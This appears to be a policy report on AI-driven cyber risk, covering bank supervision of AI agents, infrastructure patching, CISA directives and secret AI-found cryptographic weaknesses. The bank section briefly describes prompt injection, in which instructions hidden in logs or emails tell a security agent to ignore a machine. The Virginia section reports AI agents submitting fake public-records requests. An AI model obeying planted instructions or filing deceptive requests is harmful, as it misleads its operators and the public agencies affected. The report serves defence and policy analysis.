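On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence" in line with the president's order. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) lists the six headings that examiners consider: purpose (what an agent may do), risk (what happens if it is wrong), control (what limits it), oversight (who is accountable), resilience (how the bank recovers from a failure) and assurance (whether anyone has tested the controls).

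The OCC judges an agent mainly by the consequences of its actions rather than its sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes four levels of risk. The highest covers systems that act partly or fully on their own and could seriously affect customers or finances. The OCC also asks whether an action can be reversed, which is especially useful for cyber defence. An agent that wrongly disconnects an employee's laptop causes an hour's inconvenience, but if it disconnects the payment system, thousands of payments may miss their deadlines, and reconnecting the system won't undo the delays.

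Requiring a person to approve every action would remove much of the benefit of an automated defence. According to the ESRB, waiting for approval gives attackers more time inside a bank's systems, while responding immediately might interrupt the bank's services. A bank could let agents isolate single machines and block suspicious connections on their own, but require approval before they change a payment system. The OCC expects whoever gives that approval to have the knowledge, information and authority to refuse, and a person who simply approves 300 requests a night would not meet that standard.

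Agents also give attackers a new target. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) mentions prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the agent will read. A security agent reads error logs and incoming emails, so an attacker could use them to hide an instruction to ignore a certain machine. Limits that the agent can't change, such as a maximum number of actions per hour, reduce the damage if the attack succeeds.

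The OCC states that the framework creates no enforceable standards and that banks don't have to assess themselves against it. The framework mainly covers AI that banks use, so it doesn't specify how quickly they should patch flaws or recover from an attack.

### Recovery after a successful attack

Some attacks will succeed even against a bank that patches quickly, because it can't patch a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Buch advised banks to assume that intruders will get past their outer defences. A senior executive at a large European bank told Reuters in October that there were fears of major damage to banking and financial markets within six months.

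Ordinary backups may not be enough, because an intruder who has been inside for weeks may have altered them or may control the login system that staff need to restore them. British supervisors are therefore encouraging the largest banks to examine "bare metal" recovery, Khaleej Times reports. This means having a system, independent of the bank's main technology, that can take over if the main one is compromised.

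A realistic test starts by assuming that the main network is unusable. Staff have to log in without it, rebuild the payment system from backups and check that the backups don't contain the intruder's changes. If the latest clean backup is from 2 am and the attack came at noon, they also have to work out which of the morning's payments went through, because repeating them all would be as bad as losing them. The examiner should ask how many hours this took, because a written plan is weak evidence that the recovery will work.

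DORA requires banks to restore backups on systems separate from the originals and to test their continuity plans at least once a year. Since March 2025, British rules have required each bank to be able to keep disruption to each important service within a limit it sets, even in severe but plausible conditions. Neither set of rules requires a complete independent recovery system. Reuters' sources said that such systems are expensive and that UK authorities intend to work with the industry on them instead of imposing new requirements.

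The expense is the best argument for caution, but it also means voluntary action may not be enough. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) notes that private firms have limited incentives to manage cyber risk adequately. Suppose an independent system costs a bank £30 million a year, and there is a 2% chance each year of an attack that the system would contain. If the attack would cost the bank £1 billion, the system saves it an average of £20 million a year, so the bank has no financial reason to buy it. If the attack would also cost other banks and customers £2 billion, the total saving averages £60 million a year, twice the system's price.

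Supervisors should therefore require the largest banks and the operators of payment systems to show that they can recover independently, and judge them by measured recovery time rather than by the technology they bought. This requirement would suit small banks poorly. The ESRB points out that many security costs are fixed, so they weigh more heavily on firms with fewer resources. Small banks can share some of these costs. In the United States, banks in the Sheltered Harbor scheme store protected copies of customers' account data every night in a common format, apart from their own systems. If a small bank's systems fail, it can use these copies to restore customers' access to their money without having to build a duplicate set of systems.

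## Utilities, hospitals and public agencies that patch slowly

A regulator can press a bank to patch faster, and a large bank can hire people to do it. But a town's water utility may have only one technician to look after both the pumps and the office computers, and it may rely on a controller whose manufacturer closed years ago.

### Why the equipment stays unpatched

A software company can install an update on a few of its servers, watch for problems and reverse it if something breaks. A water plant may have only one controller for dosing chlorine, and restarting it stops the dosing. If the patch changes how the controller reads a sensor, the dose may be wrong. To install the patch safely, the plant needs a spare controller for testing, someone who understands the process, and a few hours when it can run without the main controller. Power stations save such work for planned shutdowns. American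 nuclear reactors normally stop to refuel every 18 to 24 months, so a patch that can only be installed while the reactor is offline can wait well over a year.

Hospitals usually can't change the software in a scanner or an infusion pump. The manufacturer controls it, and has shown regulators that the device is safe with a particular version. The US Food and Drug Administration says it usually doesn't need to review changes that only improve security, though people sometimes blame certification for slow patches. The manufacturer still has to test the patch on every model it supports. If it has gone out of business or dropped the product, a working scanner will never get another patch, and replacing it can cost more than a million dollars.

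### What operators can do instead

An operator that can't remove a flaw can make it harder for attackers to reach, or prepare to work without the affected machine. These measures protect against different attacks.

| Measure | Protects against | Does not protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Take the device off the internet | Attackers who scan the internet for vulnerable equipment | Intruders who come in through an office computer or a supplier |
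| Separate the control network from the office network | Infections that spread from email or billing systems | An infected laptop or memory stick that a contractor brings in |
| Disconnect vital equipment from every other network | Remote commands during a crisis | Malicious software already on the equipment |
| Keep clean backups and spare parts | A long outage after an attacker alters or erases a controller | The attack itself |
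| Run the plant by hand | Loss of the computers | Damaged machinery, or too few trained staff |

The first and often cheapest measure is to disconnect controllers from the internet, which operators can do without changing the controllers' software. Many controllers are online only because an engineer once wanted to adjust them from home.

Complete disconnection takes much more preparation. In its guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) calls physical isolation the most effective protection, but isolation requires vital systems to share no equipment with other networks, so an operator has to build the separation in advance. The centre also expects isolation to force some work back to manual processes.

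CISA gave similar advice when it launched its CI Fortify initiative on 5 May. According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, operators should assume that the internet, telephones and suppliers may be unreliable and that attackers may already have some access to the control network. They should decide which customers they must keep serving, and plan to run in isolation for weeks to months. A waterworks, for example, might keep full pressure for the hospital and the fire hydrants and reduce it for everyone else.

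During weeks of isolation, the manufacturer can't repair a machine remotely, and software that has to renew its license online could stop working. Patches also arrive more slowly because someone has to carry them in by hand. Many utilities no longer have the staff to operate equipment manually. A company that automated its pumping stations and kept a crew of three can't send people to twenty valves around the clock.

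CI Fortify is voluntary, but Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) describes an emerging expectation that operators can keep services going while disconnected. An insurer could cite the guidance after an attack, even if no regulator had enforced it.

### The directives to federal agencies

Executive Order 14409 gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives that would speed up the defense of civilian federal agencies' systems. CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 eight days later, on 10 June 2026. The directive sets deadlines based on whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether CISA lists the flaw as one that attackers already use, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attacker would gain.

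Federal civilian agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, whereas earlier federal deadlines averaged two to three weeks. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (2026) describes the three-day cases as meeting all four conditions, but Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that three are enough. In the most severe cases, agencies must also check whether someone broke in before the patch, because a patch generally doesn't remove an intruder.

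The directive also specifies which flaws can wait, and that is at least as useful to a small team. Chris Butera of CISA told Federal News Network that at one agency, 1% of flaws would need fixing within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next system update. These figures cover only one unnamed agency, which CISA chose. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet the three-day deadline. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines, so there are no results yet.

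Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) points out that the guidance doesn't address flaws with no patch, which are a large part of the problem with old equipment. An earlier directive, from February, deals with some of these flaws by requiring agencies to replace routers, firewalls and similar devices that their makers no longer support. Agencies have 12 to 18 months, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026). In October the acting federal chief information security officer, Michael Duffy, said a council of agency security chiefs was working to speed up the replacements, MeriTalk reported.

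None of this binds a private hospital or a city's waterworks. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," Butera told AFCEA, a defense and intelligence association. CISA urges everyone else to follow the June directive voluntarily. Some cloud providers will have to change anyway, because FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same December date for its own new rules on handling flaws, and a utility that rents one of those services may benefit without doing anything.

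Applying the three-day deadline to industrial equipment could do harm. A plant that installs an untested patch on its only chlorine controller may reduce the risk of an attack, but it could also cause an accident. The directive's four questions are a better guide, because an operator can change the answer to the first by taking the controller off the internet.

### Tools and grants

The executive order calls for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get easier access to security tools, including the most capable AI models "where appropriate". But it only instructs CISA to issue directives and guidance to that end. The order provides no money of its own, and everything in it depends on what Congress has appropriated. In November the White House cited the Gold Eagle clearinghouse as a way to expand private companies' access to advanced models, according to EdexLive's *White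 House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*.

The order also gave the White House budget office 30 days to look for federal grant programs with available money. The White House wanted that money to go to "applicants developing advanced AI vulnerability detection", so any grants would fund finding flaws rather than fixing them. A rural hospital that needs $80,000 to replace its firewalls would not qualify. The order didn't require the budget office to publish its findings or award any grants, and press accounts of the White House's 25 November review of its cyber programs mention no resulting grants.

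### Whether finding more flaws helps

Suppose a waterworks has an internet-connected control system with 50 known flaws, each with a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker in. Taking the system off the internet cuts the chance for each flaw to 0.1%. The table shows the chance of at least one successful attack in a year, assuming the flaws are independent. The inputs are illustrative.

| Situation | Known flaws | Chance of a successful attack |
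|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 50 | 39% |
| The operator patches 10 flaws | 40 | 33% |
| Finders publish 50 more flaws and the operator patches none | 100 | 63% |
| The same 100 flaws, with the system off the internet | 100 | 10% |

For this operator, publishing more flaws makes things worse, and patching ten of them helps only a little. Disconnecting the system helps far more and also protects against flaws nobody has found yet.

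Attackers can find unpublished flaws with their own AI models, so an operator isn't safe just because nobody has told it about any. New findings help when they reach the manufacturer before it sells the next controller, or when they come with an instruction the operator can follow the same day, such as turning off remote login. A report of a critical flaw in a pump controller, with no patch or other instructions, only adds to a list of work the technician already can't finish.

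### CISA's capacity to help

Small operators need someone to tell them which few problems to deal with first. CISA does this work, but by June 2026 it had lost more than 1,000 of the roughly 3,400 staff it had at the end of the Biden administration, according to CyberScoop's *Trump budget boss Russell Vought open to re-staffing CISA* (2026). Utility Dive reported that the Trump administration also closed offices that managed partnerships with states and businesses, and withdrew funding from a state and local cybersecurity group.

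The administration proposed more cuts to CISA for 2027. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* puts them at $385 million and about 867 positions, whereas Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported up to $707 million and 766 jobs. At a hearing on 19 November, Senator Elissa Slotkin said the cuts would hit the programs that warn utilities and states. She cited a threat to water systems that CISA had identified in July and briefed states about.

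The administration has begun rehiring. On 25 November the White House said CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected more than 400 others in the coming months, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026). The administration has also waived hiring limits for the agency. Speakers at the November hearing put the shortfall since January 2025 at nearly 1,000. If all the expected hires arrive and nobody else leaves, CISA will still be 400 to 600 people short, depending on whether the speakers' figure already counted the first 200. New staff will also need time to build the working relationships that utility managers had with the people who left.

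Michael LoSapio, the nominee for CISA director, told senators that more money doesn't necessarily mean more security and that he would look for gaps before asking for more funding. That is a fair position for someone who hasn't started the job, but CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025, and a long review would add to the delay. Nobody has published a measurement of how the cuts affected operators. In August, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine those effects (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026)).

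CISA is not part of the Super Intelligence Force, although the task force covers energy, transport and the water supply. Geller reports that the task force will coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, which is much of what CISA already does. If the task force sets priorities without consulting the CISA staff who visit water plants, it may keep producing measures that find flaws for operators who can't fix them.

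### What sector regulators can require

Electricity has the strictest rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid and large power stations, and breaking one can bring a fine of more than $1 million a day. For the more important control systems, an operator must check for new patches at least every 35 days. It then has another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk without it. A plan suits equipment that can't be shut down. But the two periods add up to 70 days, a very long time when a model can build an exploit from a patch in hours. A rule could still allow plans but require the operator to limit exposure within a day or two. States regulate the local lines that deliver power to homes, and the federal standards mostly don't cover them.

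Water systems are under much weaker rules. Federal law requires that every five years, systems serving more than 3,300 people assess their risks, including risks to computer systems, and write an emergency plan. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to go further by telling states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections. Three states sued, with support from water industry associations. A federal court paused the requirement, and the EPA withdrew it that October. The next year the agency reported that over 70% of the systems it had inspected were violating the law's basic requirements. Some had never changed the default passwords on their equipment.

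A regulator can act quickly if it already has the power, as happened with pipelines. In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the US East Coast. By July the Transportation Security Administration had ordered pipeline operators to adopt specific protections by set dates, write a recovery plan and review their network design every year, according to the White House's *Biden Administration Announces Further Actions to Protect U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2021). Operators complained that the rules were too rigid for industrial equipment. A year later the agency rewrote them to specify the results required and let operators choose the method.

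Australia has a general law in addition to its advice on isolation. Under the law, operators of many critical assets, including power stations and some hospitals, must keep a risk management program and follow a recognised cybersecurity framework. But the law covers only water utilities that serve at least 100,000 connections, so the smallest are exempt in Australia too.

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed making CISA and other agencies update the risk plans for all 16 infrastructure sectors within nine months and every two years after that. His office told Federal News Network that some plans were a decade old. Updated plans would help regulators notice gaps like the one in the water sector, but only Congress can give the EPA clear authority to close it.

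### Virginia's directive

States can at least give orders about their own systems. On 23 October, Governor Abigail Spanberger of Virginia signed Executive Directive 6 after Anthropic AI agents submitted fake public-records requests through a state education website. According to Potomac Local's *Virginia orders plans to address artificial intelligence cyber threats* (2026), officials understood that the agents had not reached any sensitive information.

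The directive creates a Cyber Consortium, which will adopt one statewide plan for preventing and responding to attacks and another for strengthening infrastructure. SC Media reports that the consortium's members will come from state agencies, universities and companies. The state's AI task force must send an independent team to review privacy and security across connected state data systems.

The independent review is the most promising part, because agencies tend to be lenient about their own weaknesses. But the directive provides no funding and sets no completion date. An agency that learns it has 300 unsupported machines will have to pay for replacements from its existing budget or wait for the legislature to fund them.

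### Money, minimum standards and shared scanning

Grants are the most direct help for operators that know what is wrong but can't afford to fix it. The 2021 infrastructure law provided $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity, with a share reserved for rural areas. One-off grants work well for buying firewalls and spare controllers, but they are poorly suited to hiring a technician, whose salary continues after the grant ends. Several small utilities could share one technician if a state paid the salary permanently.

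Mandatory standards reach operators that would never apply for a grant. As with banks, fixed costs make these standards hardest on small operators. A $200,000 project costs 50 cents per household in a city of 400,000 households and $100 per household in a town of 2,000. A standard that comes without funding could therefore push a small waterworks to neglect its pipes so it can pass a cybersecurity inspection.

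Central scanning is the cheapest of the three per operator. CISA scans federal agencies' internet-facing systems through a service called Cyber Hygiene, and has offered it free to utilities and local governments. These scans find equipment that attackers could also find, and they need no expertise from the operator. Since 2021 CISA has also been able to subpoena an internet provider to identify the owner of a vulnerable infrastructure device, so it can warn owners that never signed up, though any owner can ignore a warning. Scanning from outside can't reach the control network, and active scanning inside that network can crash old controllers.

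Scanning works best when somebody has a duty to act on the results and the money to do so. Legislators could start with a short standard requiring every utility and hospital to keep control equipment from connecting directly to the internet, replace default passwords, and test each year that they can restore backups and run essential services by hand. CISA could scan the internet for exposed control equipment, and grants could go first to small operators that have it. Deadlines for patching industrial equipment could wait until operators have spare machines to test the patches on.

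## The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced cryptographic weaknesses that researchers at each company had found while testing unreleased models. A manufacturer that still exists can patch a flaw in its pump controller, but no single company can patch these weaknesses, because they lie in mathematics that many products share. The companies had told the US government before the announcement, but nobody has told the public which methods are affected.

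### What encryption and signatures do

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Two machines that have never been in contact, such as a phone and a bank's server, have to agree on a key while others may be listening. They do this with public-key cryptography, in which each machine keeps one number private and publishes another that it has calculated from the first. The calculation is quick, but no one has publicly shown a practical way to reverse it.

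RSA, one of the oldest public-key methods, relies on multiplication. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233 and, with a little patience, work back to the two primes. RSA-2048 uses a number with 617 digits, and nobody has publicly factored one of that size. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures many websites as well as bitcoin, starts from a point on a curve and repeats the same step a secret number of times. The end point is public, but working out the number of steps from it is extremely hard.

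A digital signature uses similar mathematics to prove where something came from. The signer combines a message with the private number, and anyone can check the result against the public one. A substation controller can check the manufacturer's signature on new firmware before installing it. A browser checks a bank's certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular public number belongs to that bank.

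An attacker who could reverse the mathematics behind key agreement could read traffic recorded years ago. Reversing the mathematics behind signatures would let an attacker impersonate a bank or get a controller to accept forged firmware.

### Why nobody can issue a patch

Developers can fix many software flaws by correcting a few lines of code, but a weak algorithm remains weak even when a product implements it correctly. The product's maker has to replace the algorithm, and every machine the product communicates with has to support the new one.

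Suppose a power company controls 300 substations over encrypted links. Updating the control room software doesn't help until the substation controllers support the same algorithm. The company also needs new certificates, which each controller will reject unless it has the signer's new public key.

Older controllers may not have enough memory for the replacement signatures. A common type of elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes, whereas a signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA, the main American replacement, is 2,420. Some controllers can't change at all because the chip that checks their firmware has a fixed algorithm and key. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the NSA warns that buying equipment without the new protections could "require costly hardware replacement".

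The control room has to keep accepting the old algorithm until the last substation has changed over. While it does, an attacker could pose as a controller that supports only that algorithm, so the company isn't fully protected until it turns the algorithm off.

The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, though nobody has yet built one. The US standards body NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. They rely on different mathematics, so they also avoid the weaknesses that the AI models found.

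### How the news came out

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the affair to private talks that began in the summer. According to a copy of the article posted on LessWrong (interstice, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause. *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (The Block, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic had paused this work in October and Google in November.

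On 30 November Anthropic published research in which unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical quantum attack on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA and its companion standard for key agreement, ML-KEM. The attack was a possible problem for these new methods, whereas the secret findings concerned the old ones.

Two days later the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) announced in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement of support. Many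 readers assumed that the announcements concerned Anthropic's lattice papers.

Britain corrected that on 3 December, when Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms already in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) adds that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. When OpenAI and Anthropic issued a public statement on 5 December, the White House promoted it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes this as a coordinated effort to calm people after a week of mixed messages.

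Bitcoin fell below $49,000 on Friday 4 December for the first time since February 2024, and on Sunday it stood at about $46,600, more than 20% lower than a week earlier. The fall shows how worried traders were, but they didn't know whether the weaknesses affected bitcoin. The most alarming rumor, that RSA-2048 had been broken, seems to have been wrong. Faisal (2026) reports that it was not broken in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, which draws on reports in the Financial Times and the New York Times.

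### What the statements leave open

The developers and both governments agree that the weaknesses are real and that the public is in no immediate danger. The developers also say the American post-quantum standards don't have these weaknesses. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long the companies and the government have known. It is also unclear from the joint statement whether the two companies found the same weakness.

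The agencies ruled out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. If an attack needed enormous computing power for each key, criminals could not use it to empty ordinary bank accounts, but a hostile state might still pay for it to obtain one especially valuable key, such as the one that signs firmware for a common industrial controller. This is consistent with VandeHei's article, which says the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

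The NSA's guidance contains hints about the weaknesses, but they are hard to interpret. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators to remove several methods, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. The NSA also suggests RSA with a longer, 3,072-bit key as a stopgap. But it had never approved the listed methods for these operators' networks, so the list may only restate old policy. Nic Carter, an investor quoted by The Block, suggested that a laboratory might have found a faster way to attack RSA or elliptic curves with ordinary computers. This is still a guess, though it would fit what the developers later said.

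### Deadlines set for a different threat

Governments had planned this migration around quantum computers. President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on 22 June, months before the AI findings became public. The order warns that adversaries may collect encrypted information now and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer.

| Systems | Date | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 | Yes |
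| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own systems | First half of 2027 | No, the companies chose it |
| Most important federal civilian systems, key agreement | End of 2030 | Yes |
| Most important federal civilian systems, signatures | End of 2031 | Yes |
| Highest-priority British systems | Start of 2031 | No, NCSC advice |
| All British systems | 2035 | No, NCSC advice |
| Privately owned US infrastructure | None in the order | – |

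The binding deadlines are not very strict. A civilian agency that misses the new deadline has to explain why to the White House budget office, according to CyberScoop's *Trump executive orders speed up post-quantum migration, boost industry*. The order's stated policy is only "to assist" infrastructure operators, according to the text reprinted in Embedded Computing Design's *President Trump Announces Executive Order 14412* (2026).

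The order gave CISA 180 days, until 19 December, to publish guidance on a "cryptographic bill of materials", according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Trump sets US agencies a deadline for post-quantum migration*. This list of the algorithms inside a product could soon help utilities. A water company that can't inspect the chip in a sealed controller can refuse to buy another controller without such a list.

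Whitehouse called Britain's timetable "sufficient in order to manage the risk effectively" and said the NCSC would keep it under review, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He pointed out that 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. That share probably reflects browsers and large websites, which update easily, and may cover only key agreement, not signatures. Large organisations' internal networks will take much longer to update. LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'* reports that Whitehouse compared the task to the Y2K bug, when companies had to check software everywhere before 2000. Railways, motorways and airports are reportedly among the most exposed infrastructure. Kemi Badenoch, the opposition leader, said the 2031 date was too late.

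OpenAI and Anthropic have brought their own migration forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. Both companies know what the weaknesses are, and their new date is more than three years earlier than the NCSC's date for a British power grid. They may have chosen it only because they are rich, have modern equipment and face determined enemies. But operators that can't see the evidence still have good reason to treat the earlier date as a sign that they should migrate sooner too.

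Anthropic's lattice papers are a reminder that the new standards could weaken too, which might mean replacing all this equipment a second time. One precaution is crypto-agility, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* describes as a separate layer between a program and its encryption. The program requests encryption for a message and a central policy determines the algorithm, so engineers can change the algorithm without rewriting the program. Another precaution is a hybrid scheme, which combines several methods so that an attacker has to break all of them.

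Operators that can't replace their equipment can still partly protect it. An attacker who can't reach a controller can't use a forged signature on it, so taking the controller off the internet helps here too. A utility can also avoid public-key methods by having a technician carry a secret key to each site. That is practical for a few dozen pumping stations but not for a bank with millions of customers.

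### What secrecy costs

The case for secrecy is stronger for these weaknesses than for most software flaws. Publishing the method could expose a vast number of machines at once, and vendors can't replace them within the usual 90-day disclosure period. Even naming the algorithm would show other laboratories which problem to give their models.

But there are only a few problems to choose from, so a foreign laboratory can set its models to work on factoring and elliptic curves at the same time. Hospitals can't replace all their equipment at once. Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 devices, of which 400 use the weak algorithm, and can replace 200 a year. If it knew which algorithm was weak, it could protect all 400 in two years. If it had to choose at random, about 240 of them would still be exposed by then. Replacing the other devices would still be useful, because quantum computers threaten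 them too, but it is less urgent.

The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the agencies' statement gives banks and other financial firms no timelines, technical requirements or details of the affected cryptography.

Independent cryptographers can't check the official assessment of the secret findings either, so the public has to rely on statements from two governments and the companies. Anthropic, by contrast, showed its lattice research results to the government and to outside experts in a new body called the Cryptography Incident Review Group before publishing them. Several members then explained publicly how serious the attack was. In Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell says that running it would take far more computing resources than is realistic, and Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan says Anthropic found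 no improved attack on the adopted standards.

A panel like this could examine the secret findings in confidence and publish a signed opinion on their severity. The companies could also publish a hash of each finding, as Anthropic does for software flaws, though their joint statement doesn't mention hashes.

Meanwhile, others may make the same discovery. Ta Nea's *Η NSA «φρενάρει» την έρευνα για την κρυπτογράφηση με τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. Even if the daily chance of rediscovery were 0.05%, a tenth of the lower rate assumed earlier for software flaws, the cumulative chance would be about 10% by the end of June 2027 and 52% by the start of 2031. At that rate, the secret would probably last through the developers' own migration, but a grid operator working to the 2031 date would face roughly even odds of rediscovery before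 it finished.

### Other ways to disclose

Cryptographers normally publish attacks in full, and this has worked well when an attack was far from practical. In 2005 researchers published a theoretical attack on SHA-1, a function that many digital signatures relied on. Nobody demonstrated a practical version until 2017, which gave everyone 12 years to prepare. Browsers stopped accepting certificates that used SHA-1 around the same time. Full disclosure would be much more dangerous now if VandeHei's article is right that enough computing power might already make an attack possible.

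The companies and officials have instead told a few organisations. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote "Yes, we were briefed on something" in a post quoted in LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. Briefing Cloudflare makes sense because it handles traffic for many websites and can protect their visitors without disclosing the details. Makers of browsers, chips and industrial controllers have an equally good claim to be briefed, as do the authorities that issue certificates.

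Nobody has published how officials and developers choose whom to brief. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained of having to make decisions based on "whisper networks". Anyone fully briefed may also know whether bitcoin is in danger, which would be very valuable to a trader. A fair system would publish its criteria and bar the people it briefs from trading on what they learn.

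With a fixed timetable, researchers can keep a flaw secret at first and then warn everyone. In 2017 researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that chips made by the German company Infineon generated weak RSA keys. They told Infineon in February and agreed to wait eight months before going public. In October they released a tool that let owners check whether their keys were weak, about two weeks before publishing the method that attackers could use to exploit the weakness. Estonia, which had received a warning in August, used the chips in about 760,000 identity cards. It suspended the cards' certificates in early November and let people update them.

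The December findings will take longer to deal with because far more manufacturers are involved. But the developers could name the algorithms well before they publish the method, and should do so by the end of June 2027, when they expect to have finished protecting themselves. The method could stay secret until independent reviewers judged that the most important systems had moved off those algorithms, or until somebody else published it. Naming the algorithms would help rival laboratories a little, but they have known since 2 December that there is something to find. If the developers stayed silent after June, they would be protected while everyone else still didn't know which algorithms were weak.

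### Which rules applied

No general US or EU law specified what the developers had to do, and a public algorithm has no vendor for them to notify. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the companies should act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". But the accord of 29 September does not require companies to report weaknesses in other people's cryptography.

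The developers seem to have followed private requests from the NSA. According to Faisal, the New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the NSA. AFP inferred from the companies' joint statement that they were still running tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Both accounts could be true if the small team is doing the testing.

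VandeHei claims that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If this is true, the review that the June order on AI made voluntary is now close to a veto, and the public has seen no time limit, written reasons or right of appeal for it.

The NSA may turn its requests into rules. On 6 December Reuters reported that the agency was considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, and limits on commercial models' ability to find weaknesses. Under the proposals, the NSA would also see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

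Intelligence officials reasonably fear that China could steal the research from the companies, and clearances might reduce that risk. But the rules would apply only to American laboratories. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters. In the 1990s the US government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption software. Foreign cryptographers at American companies might also lose access to their own work if the government classified it, Ta Nea reports.

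Giving the NSA a first look would also worsen its conflict of interest, because it would learn about new ways to break encryption before the people responsible for replacing that encryption. A better rule would send each finding to NIST, the civilian body that writes the standards, when the NSA gets it. That would add little risk of a leak, since CAISI, part of NIST, has reportedly known about the companies' progress for months.
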